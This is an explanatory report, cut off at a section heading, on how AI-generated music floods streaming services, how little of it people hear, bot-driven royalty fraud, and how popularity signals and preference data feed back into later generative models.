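# How a flood of AI-generated culture affects human taste and the training data of later models

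## What is an AI-flooded cultural market, and how could it affect taste and training data?

A cultural market is a setting where many works compete for people's limited attention, such as a streaming service, a bookshop or an online games store. Generative models, programs that learn patterns from existing works and produce new ones on request, can now supply these markets with almost unlimited songs, pictures, stories and games. A market is AI-flooded when much of its new supply is made wholly or almost wholly by such models. The flood might change what people like, and it might also change later models, because they learn from people's works and choices.

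An invented example shows how the two possibilities connect. A man asks a song generator for a slow country ballad about a lighthouse. It produces two versions, and he keeps the second. A distributor sends the ballad to a streaming service that carries millions of other songs, and the service's recommendation software adds it to some playlists. Most listeners skip it, but a few hundred hear it to the end and forty save it. One of the forty is a nurse who has heard dozens of similar ballads over the winter and has grown slightly fonder of their smooth, close singing. The next year, a company trains a new generator on a collection of recordings and listening data that includes the ballad, the forty saves and the man's choice of the second version. The new generator's songs are slightly more like the ballad, and people upload those too.

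The song passes through four links. In the first, from supply to attention, people hear the song. In the second, from attention to taste, hearing it changes what the nurse likes. In the third, from taste to data, people's choices and the works those choices keep in circulation enter a training collection. In the fourth, from data to model, training on that collection changes what the next generator produces. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes the same loop for culture at large, in which user choices generate training data and the resulting models shape later preferences.

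Each link can be strong, weak or absent. Songs that nobody plays cannot change anyone's taste, however many there are. The nurse might hear ballads all winter without her taste changing. A company might train only on old, licensed recordings and ignore saves, or it might collect the ballad and then filter it out. The full loop needs all four links, but one strong link can matter on its own. For example, musicians lose plays to AI-generated songs even if nobody's taste changes. The ballad can also reach training data without any listeners if a program copies the whole streaming catalogue.

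Companies already do several of the things in the story. Suno, which generates full songs from text requests, produces two versions each time and uses signals about which one the user preferred, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. Suno trained v6, released in September 2026, on licensed Warner music and user data, and carried over what it had learned about preferences from earlier models, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Suno has also admitted in a court filing that it obtained training audio from YouTube, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. A hacker quoted in 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* said the company had collected millions of songs and lyrics.

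It is less clear how much AI-generated songs themselves contributed to v6. Suno says the user data consists of preferences and excludes audio that users uploaded. Universal and Sony companies allege in a lawsuit that Suno exploited their recordings in developing v6, partly through the outputs and preference signals of earlier models. No court has ruled on the allegation, as Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) note in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*.

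### Scarce attention and its distribution

A person who listens to music for two hours a day hears about forty three-minute songs, which comes to fewer than 15,000 plays a year. Doubling the catalogue doesn't add to those two hours, so each play of a new song replaces a play of another unless people start listening for longer. Upload figures are therefore a poor guide to influence. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) distinguishes the rate at which people create AI-generated content on social media and streaming services from that content's appeal to an audience.

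Nobody can sample millions of songs before picking one, so people rely on popularity signals, which are visible signs of what others chose, such as play counts, charts, likes and the number of reviews a book has. Recommendation software uses similar records. Popularity signals therefore reflect past attention and also steer future attention. This can create cumulative advantage, where a work attracts an audience because it already has one.

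Researchers often use the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally attention is divided among works. It is 0 when all works do equally well and approaches 1 when one work out of many gets all the attention. Suppose five songs share 100 plays, split 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4. The differences in plays between the ten possible pairs (40 for 60 and 20, 50 for 60 and 10, and so on) add up to 252. Dividing this by the number of songs squared times the average number of plays (25 × 20 = 500) gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.50. If each song had 20 plays, it would be 0. If one song had all 100, it would be 0.80, the maximum for five songs. This maximum gets closer to 1 as the number of songs increases.

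A flood of new works can raise the Gini coefficient even if listeners don't change what they play. Adding five songs that nobody plays, with all other plays unchanged, raises it from 0.50 to 0.75. A rising coefficient in a growing catalogue can therefore mean that attention has become more concentrated, or only that the catalogue contains more unheard works. The coefficient also doesn't measure diversity, meaning how much the works differ from one another. Five nearly identical ballads with 20 plays each score 0, as would five very different songs with 20 plays each.

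### Choice, stated preference and taste

When the nurse plays the lighthouse ballad because it comes on next while she is cooking, she makes a choice, a single act that depends on what is on offer and how much effort each option takes. If asked to compare the ballad with a rough folk recording, she may say that the folk song is better, which is a stated preference. If she keeps returning to folk over many months, in different settings and from different selections of music, she has a taste for it. A taste is a fairly stable tendency to like some kinds of work more than others.

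The three can differ, and a flood makes this more likely because it changes what people have to choose from. If ballads fill half the evening playlist, the nurse will play more ballads even if her taste hasn't changed. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with human judgments, describes related difficulties in collecting such judgments. Wanting something differs from judging one thing better than another, the way a screen presents the options influences the answer, and developers sometimes infer preferences from behaviour such as the time a person spends on a page. Preferences also change with experience, but the standard mathematics of rewards assumes they are fixed.

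### How a generative model learns from works and choices

Training usually starts with existing works, in a stage called pretraining. For music, software first turns each recording into a sequence of numbers. Modrzejewski and colleagues use the example of MusicGen, an openly released generator. Its encoder cuts every second of sound into 50 short frames and turns each frame into four numbers called tokens. A token can take any of 2,048 values, and thirty seconds of music become 6,000 tokens. The model uses the earlier tokens to assign a probability to each possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. MusicGen was trained this way on about 20,000 hours of licensed music. The trained model can then produce new music by drawing tokens from its own probabilities, step by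 step.

Language models learn from text in much the same way. Many image and music generators instead learn to remove noise that engineers have added to a picture or recording. With either method, what is common in the training data tends to become common in the output. A hundred thousand smooth ballads therefore influence a pretrained model by their number, even if hardly anyone listens to them, unless the company removes them or gives them less weight.

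A pretrained model imitates the works it was trained on, including dull and clumsy ones. Developers therefore usually add a stage that uses preference data, records of which of several outputs a person or a model judged better. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes starting from about 500 prompts, making four combinations of description and lyrics from each, and generating four songs per combination. Music experts rank each group of four songs, and the developers keep the two that the experts judged furthest apart, which yields about 2,000 pairs. Ordinary users also supply preference data. The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures per request, and Lambert describes how users' selections feed back into training.

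Many developers then train a reward model, a separate model that gives each output a score, its reward, and predicts from the scores which output people will prefer. The prediction normally follows the Bradley-Terry rule, which *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) sets out for music. The chance that song A beats song B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

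$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the ballad has a reward of 1.5 and the folk song 0.5, the difference is 1 and the ballad should win about 73 per cent of comparisons. Rewards of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same percentage. The reward model starts training with poor scores, and each recorded comparison corrects them. The correction is small when a listener picks the ballad, the expected winner, and larger when a listener picks the folk song. That larger correction raises the folk song's score relative to the ballad's.

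Once the reward model is trained, the generator produces new songs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of song more probable. A penalty usually limits how far the generator moves from the pretrained model. Some methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on the pairs. The *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture, with reward models for musicality, accurate lyrics and agreement with the prompt.

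A comparison only ranks the options offered. If both versions of a song are smooth ballads, the record shows which one the listener preferred, but not whether they wanted something rougher. A model can also be the judge. In *LeVo 2* (2026), an automatic aesthetic score selects the top 0.5 per cent of songs in each category for one stage of training. This is an example of curation, the selection of which outputs people or models keep, share or use for training.

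Two possible problems, model collapse and mode collapse, are easy to confuse because their names are similar. In model collapse, models lose accuracy and rare content as developers train each generation on the output of earlier models. In mode collapse, one model's outputs narrow to a few typical forms, often after training on preferences.

### What evidence bears on each link

Researchers can use platforms' records of uploads, plays and saves to study how the supply of works affects what gets attention. These records cover real behaviour by very large numbers of people and can show how much listening goes to AI-generated works, although the software that identifies such works makes mistakes. The records are also weak evidence of why listening changes. If plays of ballads rise, listeners may have sought ballads out, or the recommendation software may have served more of them. To isolate a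 cause, researchers build artificial markets in which they randomly assign people to versions of the same song list, for instance with and without visible play counts. These experiments are less realistic because participants usually take part briefly and with little at stake.

Measuring how attention affects taste takes more demanding experiments with people. Researchers have to assign exposure at random and measure liking before and after. They also have to include works that were not part of the exposure, because a listener can grow fond of one ballad without growing fond of ballads in general. They then have to measure liking again later, since a liking that fades overnight is hardly a change of taste. Play counts alone cannot replace such an experiment, because the music on offer and listeners' tastes may change at the same time.

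Evidence on how taste affects training data is patchy and comes mostly from technical reports, licensing announcements, court filings and leaks. Modrzejewski and colleagues compiled comparison tables with 105 entries, 43 of which list the source of the training data only as undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. Experiments with raters can fill part of this gap by testing what affects recorded preferences besides liking, such as the order in which people heard the songs.

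Experiments with models can test how training data affects a model. Researchers train a model, generate works with it, train the next model on a chosen mixture of those works and human ones, and repeat, changing one factor at a time. They cannot control listeners this closely. These experiments can show that a given mixture damages a given kind of model, but for most commercial generators, the documents do not show whether they are ever trained on that mixture.

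A mathematical model can cover several links in the loop at once. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop with two equations. In each round the generative model produces several candidates, users tend to pick the one closest to their current taste, and the picks help train the next model. Taste then moves a fraction β of the way towards the average character of the new model's output. A β of 0.05 moves it a twentieth of the way each round, and a β of zero removes the link from attention to taste. A second number, η, sets how much weight the picked outputs get in training relative to reference data, which come from outside the loop and are usually human-made. A proof about these equations covers every case that meets its assumptions, including those no experiment could run long enough to observe. Realistic values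 for β have to come from experiments with people, and values for η from the companies that train the models.

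## How much AI-generated work is published, and how much of it do people consume?

Music has the clearest numbers because some streaming services now scan new recordings for signs of AI generation. Deezer, a French service, has done this since January 2025 and publishes its counts every few months. The 2025 figures below come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The January and April 2026 figures come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*, and the June figures come from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

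| Month | AI-generated tracks per day | Share of uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | – |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

The last row needs some care because Deezer's notes limit the figure to peak days. Deezer announced in July that AI-generated tracks had passed half of daily uploads, and The Next Web took this to mean half of everything uploaded in June. Deezer repeated the figures in October, with the same limit, in Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

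AI-generated tracks account for almost all of the growth in uploads to Deezer. In January 2025 Deezer was receiving about 100,000 tracks a day, 90,000 of them not AI-generated. Based on the April 2026 figures, it was receiving about 170,000 a day, 95,000 of them not AI-generated. The number of tracks that were not AI-generated fluctuated between those dates (it was about 77,000 in September 2025) but did not fall steadily. So far, AI-generated tracks have added to human-made uploads rather than replaced them.

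### How much of the listening is human

Some streams come from bots, programs that play songs automatically, so a share of streams can differ from a share of human listening. Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of the 2025 streams of AI-generated tracks to be fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent across its whole catalogue. A fraudulent stream is one where somebody has manipulated the play count, usually to collect royalties.

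If AI-generated tracks get 1 to 3 per cent of streams and 85 per cent of those streams are fraudulent, legitimate streams of AI-generated tracks make up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. At that rate, someone who plays forty songs a day would hear an average of 20 to 65 AI-generated songs a year.

This estimate is rough. The 85 per cent figure is for 2025, while Deezer gave the range of 1 to 3 per cent in 2026. The 85 per cent is also a maximum ("up to"). If the true figure were 70 per cent, human listening could be as high as 0.9 per cent of streams. Some of the remaining plays may come from bots that Deezer missed.

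The figures also don't show whether human listening has grown. In November 2025, AI-generated tracks had 0.5 per cent of streams on Deezer, which estimated that up to 70 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. At 70 per cent, human listening to these tracks made up 0.15 per cent of all streams, the same as the low end of the later range. The rise from 0.5 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent could therefore have come mostly from extra bots, or human listening could have tripled.

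A few acts have succeeded despite this low average. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* names two, Xania Monet and Breaking Rust, that reached the Billboard charts in the United States. Monet is an invented singer. The poet Telisha Jones writes the lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into finished recordings, so "AI-assisted" may describe Monet's songs better than "AI-generated".

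### How bots make unheard songs profitable

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay royalties from a shared pool. According to Michigan Public, each artist's share of the payouts equals their share of all streams. If a service has 100 million plays in a month and $400,000 to share out, an artist with 2 million plays gets 2 per cent of the money, or $8,000, whether the plays came from fans or bots.

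Fraudsters used to upload a few tracks and have bots play them repeatedly, which was easy to spot because an unknown artist's song suddenly had millions of plays. *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025) describes how AI generators help fraudsters avoid detection by spreading the plays across many songs. A fraudster can now make a thousand songs and have bots play each one 2,000 times, which adds up to 2 million plays without making any single song stand out. Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, allegedly collected more than $10 million this way with hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

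Streaming services have changed their payment rules in response to this fraud. Spotify pays nothing for a track until it reaches 1,000 streams, so a fraudster who spreads plays over too many tracks earns nothing. Deezer pays much less for a user's plays beyond the first 1,000, so the fraudster in the example above would need 2,000 accounts to earn full royalties on the 2 million plays.

This business needs a great many songs and no listeners at all. Uploads can therefore rise for years while demand stays flat, and the number of new tracks mainly reflects how cheap songs are to make and how much money is in the pool. According to Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception*, its total payouts grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, and large payouts attract spammers. (The fake plays also end up in the listening records that a company might use for training.)

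Deezer's figures show that most plays of AI-generated tracks are fraudulent. They don't establish its further claim that fraud is the main purpose of uploading these tracks, since a small number of uploaders could be running bots while everyone else uploads songs for fun or in the hope of an audience. Bots are also used on other music. If AI-generated tracks have at most 3 per cent of streams and 85 per cent of those are fraudulent, these fraudulent plays make up at most about 2.6 per cent of all streams. Fraud made up 8 per cent of all streams, so at least two thirds of fraudulent plays went to tracks that Deezer had not identified as AI-generated.

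### A check from Tidal

Deezer has reasons to publish numbers like these. It has sold its detector to other companies since January 2026, and a high count of AI-generated uploads is good advertising for a detector. A low share of streams going to those uploads suggests that Deezer's policies work. A second service has published its own counts using a different detector, which provides a useful check.

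Tidal, a smaller service owned by the payments company Block, released its data in November 2026. Over the previous 90 days, its system classified 43 per cent of newly delivered tracks as wholly AI-generated, according to *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026). Tidal expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 such tracks a day. Both numbers are close to Deezer's, which is some evidence that Deezer's detector isn't wildly wrong. The match is weaker evidence about other services, because distributors commonly send the same songs to many services at once.

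AI-generated tracks reached 60 per cent of uploads to Tidal on a single day, 6 November. They made up 6.3 per cent of its whole catalogue, or about 27 million recordings. GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) warns against confusing the two percentages.

Of those 27 million tracks, 96 per cent had no plays in the preceding three months. People or bots played the other million or so at least once. The 96 per cent would be more informative alongside the same figure for human-made tracks, because any catalogue of several hundred million recordings is likely to contain many that nobody plays. GeekRadar also points out that the percentage counts recordings, not listeners, so it doesn't show how often people played the other 4 per cent.

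Fraud doesn't easily explain the unplayed tracks, since a song with no plays earns a fraudster nothing. Bots may be playing these songs on other services. Tidal had stopped paying royalties on wholly AI-generated music on 29 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*, so nobody had a reason to send bots there. The uploads continued anyway. If distributors deliver songs to every service at once, a small service can't do much to reduce uploads by cutting off its own payments.

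### What the detectors can miss

Deezer's detector looks for faint traces that a generator leaves in the sound, which people usually can't hear. These traces differ between generators, so the detector can often identify which one made a song. Deezer says it misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. At that rate, 90,000 human-made uploads a day would produce fewer than nine false alarms, far too few to affect the table.

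Songs from unfamiliar generators are harder to detect. Deezer can add a new generator to its detector once it has examples, and it says the software has become better at recognising songs from generators it has no examples of. But a service can't directly count the songs it fails to detect. Tidal's system traced 94 per cent of the AI-generated tracks it found to Suno. Suno may be that dominant, or detectors may be particularly good at recognising its songs. Both services count only wholly AI-generated recordings, so a song with a human voice over an AI-generated backing track may not appear in their figures.

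Deezer's totals also don't quite match. It tagged 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025, and its daily counts imply roughly 19 million more by the end of August 2026, for a total of about 32 million. But it reports keeping more than 42 million out of recommendations over the same period. Deezer may have found older songs when it improved its detector, and it labels whole albums, which could add extra tracks. The data are good enough to show rapid growth, but not to compare months closely.

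Small detection errors matter more for Tidal because it plans to delete the tracks it identifies as AI-generated. Ircam Amplify, the French company that supplies the detector, claims a false-positive rate below 0.02 per cent. Tidal's catalogue contains about 400 million tracks that it has not tagged as AI-generated. At a rate of 0.02 per cent, a single scan of that many tracks would wrongly mark up to 80,000 human-made recordings for deletion. Musicians can challenge a mistake through a support form.

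### Low listening is partly Deezer's own doing

Since 2025, Deezer has removed every track it identifies as AI-generated from its automatic recommendations and from the playlists its staff compile. On Deezer, the lighthouse ballad from the earlier example would not have appeared in the nurse's evening playlist. She would have had to search for it, follow a link or find it in another user's playlist.

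Deezer itself says AI-generated music gets only 1 to 3 per cent of streams because the service restricts it. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of this music people would play if Deezer treated it like any other. Weak demand could also contribute to the low share, but nobody can tell from Deezer's data how much each factor matters. To find out, Deezer could recommend AI-generated songs to a random half of users and compare the two groups.

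Many people who come to Deezer from services with different rules bring their saved songs with them, and Deezer can scan these. Deezer reported in Wendel (2026), *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, that nearly 57 per cent of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 already had at least one wholly AI-generated track. For the survey itself, the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in eight countries. Of the 6,672 who used music streaming services, 74 per cent thought they had no such music in their playlists.

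The 57 per cent figure comes from people who had recently switched to Deezer, and the 74 per cent figure comes from streaming users in general. Deezer's summary puts the two side by side, as if three quarters of people denied something that was true of more than half of them. To measure how many people are mistaken, Deezer would have to ask the newcomers what they believed and then scan the same people's libraries.

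"At least one" is also a very low bar. Suppose a person has saved 500 songs, and each song has the same small chance *p* of being AI-generated. The chance that the library contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{500}$$

This reaches 57 per cent when *p* is only about 0.17 per cent, or one song in 600. Real libraries vary in size, and AI-generated songs probably cluster in some of them, but a majority of people can still have an AI-generated song while such songs make up a tiny part of what they have saved. This is consistent with the estimate that non-fraudulent plays of AI-generated music make up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. The 57 per cent figure doesn't show whether people ever played the song, whether they picked it themselves or copied it along with someone else's playlist, or whether they knew it was AI-generated.

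Listeners may well not have known that the music was AI-generated. In the 2025 edition of the survey, Ipsos played people two AI-generated songs and one human-made song, and 97 per cent could not tell which was which. Three songs make a very small test, however. Someone who guessed "AI" or "human" at random for each song would get all three right one time in eight. If the survey counted only people who got all three right, the 3 per cent who succeeded were fewer than chance would predict, which suggests that these particular songs misled people and that other songs might give a different result.

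People are more likely than before to think they have heard wholly AI-generated music. The share who said they had never listened to any fell from 39 per cent in 2025 to 32 per cent in 2026.

### How services now treat AI-generated music

The main services now have quite different rules. *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) compares four services as of December 2026, and the table adds details from the companies' announcements and other reports.

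| Service | Availability | Labels | Recommendations | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Allowed, but Deezer deletes tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months | On albums its detector identifies | None | Nothing for fraudulent plays |
| Tidal | Banned from 9 December 2026 | On detected tracks until removal | Not applicable after removal | None since June 2026 |
| Spotify | Allowed | Badge for "AI Personas", voluntary credits for songs | None for music by AI Personas | Only for tracks with at least 1,000 streams |
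| YouTube | Allowed | On YouTube Music songs where AI played a significant role | Reduced for low-quality AI music | Advertising money possible, no share of subscriptions |

Tidal has the strictest policy. It will delete wholly AI-generated recordings and expects to finish around the start of 2027. It has told distributors to stop sending them, but still accepts songs that musicians made with AI tools for tasks such as mixing. Tidal adopted the policy partly because of impersonation. It had already removed more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of using real artists' names, according to *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026).

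Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a switch that users can turn on or off to remove wholly AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from search results. In the 2025 survey, 45 per cent of streaming users said they would like to filter out such music. In 2026, 41 per cent said so, even though AI-generated uploads had multiplied.

Spotify's badge instead marks artists who are not real people. Spotify says it concerns the artist's public identity, not how the music was made. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) describes how the company reviews whether names, images and identities appear to be AI-generated. Spotify excludes music by artists with the badge from its automatic recommendations and its own playlists, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026). If the man with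 the lighthouse ballad uploaded it under his own name and photograph, he would get no badge, even though Suno generated the whole recording. He could disclose this in the song's credits, but doing so is voluntary.

Spotify has also stopped recommending 50 million tracks of what it calls slop and spam, though it has not necessarily deleted them, according to *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (Holt, 2026). That number is not comparable with Deezer's 42 million, because spam includes human-made recordings and not all AI-generated music is spam.

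YouTube is the most permissive of the four about what people can find. Waleed Diab, who runs its business with record companies, told Flynn that YouTube prefers guardrails to removal because new kinds of music might find an audience. But in Diab (2026), *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, the company says it is excluding wholly AI-generated tracks from the payments it makes out of music subscriptions. Google, which owns YouTube, also makes a music generator, Lyria.

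Because the services' rules differ so much, the share of listening on one doesn't reliably indicate the share on another. A song that Deezer hides may still appear in recommendations on YouTube, and Tidal will reject it from 9 December. Deezer's figure of 1 to 3 per cent is the best available measurement for a single service, and it reflects that service's policy.

### Web text, images and video

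The music figures don't carry over to other media. A streaming service can scan every song it receives and records every play, so it can compare supply with listening. No single organisation receives everything people publish on the web, so a researcher estimating how much web text is AI-generated has to run a detector on a sample of pages, and the result depends heavily on which sample they choose. A sample of newly created pages will include many that no one visits, much like Tidal's unplayed tracks, while a sample of search results includes only pages that a search engine has selected.

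Text also has mixed authorship more often than finished recordings do. Someone may draft an article and have a model rewrite half of it, so researchers must decide how much model-written text makes the whole page count as AI-generated. For images and video, a sample of new uploads measures supply, while a sample of users' feeds also includes the effect of the recommendation software. A high percentage from any of these methods is evidence of a flood of published AI-generated work, but measuring how much of it people consume requires records of views or reading time.

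## How do popularity signals decide which works succeed?

Two equally good songs can end up with very different audiences if listeners see what earlier listeners chose. Ordinary play counts can't show how often this happens, because each song comes out only once, so we can't see whether a hit would become a hit again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running the same small music market many times in a pair of experiments known as the Music Lab.

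The researchers took 48 songs by little-known bands from PureVolume, a website where bands posted their music, and left out any band that toured widely or already had a large following there. A student-radio DJ and a music editor checked the list and recognised none of the bands. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people visited the experiment's website, most of them from Bolt, a site popular with American teenagers. Each visitor saw a menu of band names and song titles, clicked on any song to hear it, gave it one to five stars and could then download it for free. At least half of the visitors played no more than one song.

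The website randomly assigned each person to one of nine separate copies of the market, which the researchers called worlds. In eight of them, the menu showed how many times people in that world had downloaded each song. About 700 people entered each of these worlds, and all counts started at zero. In the ninth, the independent world, about 1,400 people chose without seeing any counts. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent world to measure its appeal to this audience.

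The researchers ran the whole design twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. (People in the independent world of experiment 2 saw a column in random order.)

### Unequal and unpredictable success

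The counts changed what people listened to, and they made success more unequal in all sixteen worlds that displayed them. The figures in the table come from Salganik and Watts (2009), *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*.

| | Experiment 1 (random grid) | Experiment 2 (ranked column) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the most popular song, counts visible | about 20% | almost 50% |
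| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity, counts visible | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, no counts | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, counts visible | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

Every world had the same 48 songs, so a growing catalogue can't explain the higher Gini coefficients.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads across worlds. If a song got 2 per cent of downloads in one world, 4 per cent in another and 6 per cent in a third, the three differences are 2, 2 and 4 percentage points, and the song's unpredictability is their average, about 2.7 points. In general, if $m_{ij}$ is song *i*'s share in world *j* and there are *W* worlds,

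$$u_i = \frac{\sum_{j<k} |m_{ij} - m_{ik}|}{W(W-1)/2}$$

The unpredictability of the whole market is the average of this number over all 48 songs. Success would vary somewhat between worlds even if people ignored one another, because people like different songs. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly split the independent world into two random halves of about 700 people and compared them. In both experiments, success varied more between worlds with counts than between these halves. Success was about 50 per cent more unpredictable in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100.

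Salganik and colleagues found that the most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If a record company had tested all 48 songs on the independent world and used the results to predict downloads in one of the worlds of experiment 2, its total error would have been only 16 per cent smaller than if it had predicted the same share for every song.

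Knowing how the songs did with a different audience would have helped even less in predicting their success. Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with 2,930 people, mostly older than the teenagers in the earlier experiments. Using the results of one of its worlds to predict those of a world in experiment 2 reduced the error by only 2 per cent. Differences in taste between the two audiences explain part of the mismatch. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of experiment 2, but came fifth and sixth in the older audience's two worlds.

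The larger effect in experiment 2 has two possible causes, because popular songs had both high counts and the best places on the page. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) reviews later experiments that separated the two, including one by Hogg and Lerman in which position had twice the effect of the counts. The distinction may make little difference to a musician on a streaming service, where a chart provides both. But it matters for reducing the effect, because hiding the play counts would leave the ranking in place.

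The same review describes an analysis by Krumme and colleagues, which found that the counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If that is right, the Music Lab provides evidence about attention but little evidence about taste, because people could try popular songs more often without liking them any better. In another experiment, with only ten songs, Antenore and colleagues found no sign of social influence, perhaps because people had time to try every song.

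### How luck accumulates

A simple model is enough to produce cumulative advantage. In this model, S equally good songs each start with one play, and every new listener picks a song with probability proportional to its number of past plays. Mathematicians picture this as an urn of coloured balls, from which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour.

If ten songs start with one play each and listeners choose in proportion to plays, the first listener is equally likely to pick any of them. If that listener picks the lighthouse ballad, it then has 2 of the 11 plays, so the second listener picks it with a probability of 18 per cent, twice that of any other song. If the second listener also picks it, the probability for the third rises to 25 per cent. Later plays have less and less effect. Once the songs have 10,000 plays between them, one more play changes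 a song's share by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. The shares therefore settle, but at levels that differ from one run to the next.

With two songs, A and B, and three listeners, the sequence A, A, B has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. So do the sequences A, B, A and B, A, A, which means the chance that A gets exactly two of the three new plays is 1/4. The chances that it gets none, one or three are also 1/4 each. With S songs, every possible division of the plays among them is likewise equally likely. After very many listeners, the songs' shares are distributed like the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at S − 1 random points.

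The average size of the largest piece can be worked out with imaginary alarm clocks. Set S clocks that each ring after a random wait of one hour on average, where a clock that has already run for a while is no closer to ringing than one that has just started. Dividing each clock's wait by the sum of all the waits gives numbers that behave exactly like the pieces of the stick. With S clocks running, the first rings after 1/S hours on average. The next takes another 1/(S − 1) hours, and so on, until the last clock alone takes a further hour. The longest wait is therefore 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/S hours on average, and all the waits together average S hours. With waits of this kind the shares don't depend on the total, so dividing one average by the other gives the winner's expected share:

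$$\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{S}}{S}$$

The winning song's share is 29 per cent in a catalogue of ten songs and 5.2 per cent in a catalogue of a hundred. The winner's share is smaller in the larger catalogue, but it is 5.2 times the average song's share, compared with 2.9 times in the smaller one.

The winner is also arbitrary. All the songs are equally good, so each is equally likely to win. With ten songs, a rerun of the market would produce a different winner nine times out of ten. A researcher who saw only one run would find a clear hit and could easily invent reasons for its success.

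With S songs, the urn's expected Gini coefficient is (S − 1)/2S, or 0.49 for 48 songs. That falls within the range of 0.45 to 0.56 in experiment 2 of the Music Lab, so luck alone could produce about as much inequality between identical songs as the experiment found between different ones. But the same songs kept doing well, which would not have happened if real listeners had behaved like the urn. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds with counts, the averages for experiments 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.93.

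### Planted popularity and recovery

In the urn model, a song's expected final share of plays equals its current share. Suppose ten songs start with one play each, and an uploader uses bots to add five fake plays to one of them. That song's expected final share rises from 10 to 40 per cent, while the expected share of each other song falls to 6.7 per cent. This gives uploaders with bots a reason to use them even where the plays earn no royalties.

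Salganik and Watts tested the effect of popularity signals in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) by giving songs false popularity counts. According to Epstein and colleagues, some songs became popular because people believed they already were, but the best songs recovered their popularity in the long run. The false counts weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity. They also reduced total downloads, possibly because people who followed the counts to songs they didn't like lost interest in downloading anything.

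A good song can recover because some people don't follow the crowd. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes a possible mechanism in which many people pick the most popular option but others pick the best one, and their choices give later people a reason to pick it too. The original Music Lab data contain evidence of such a correction. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) divided each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent world. The later half matched the songs' appeal more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in experiment 1 and from 0.58 to 0.66 in experiment 2.

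Correction can be slow even when some listeners ignore the play counts. If a fraction ε of listeners in the urn model choose by appeal alone, the expected gap between a song's share of plays and its appeal shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\varepsilon}$, where *n* is the total number of plays. If half of all listeners ignore the counts, the gap halves each time the number of plays quadruples. If only one in ten does, the number of plays has to grow about a thousandfold to halve it. The effect of luck eventually disappears in both cases, but in the second, any real audience may stop looking before a good song gets the share its appeal warrants.

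### When people also make the works

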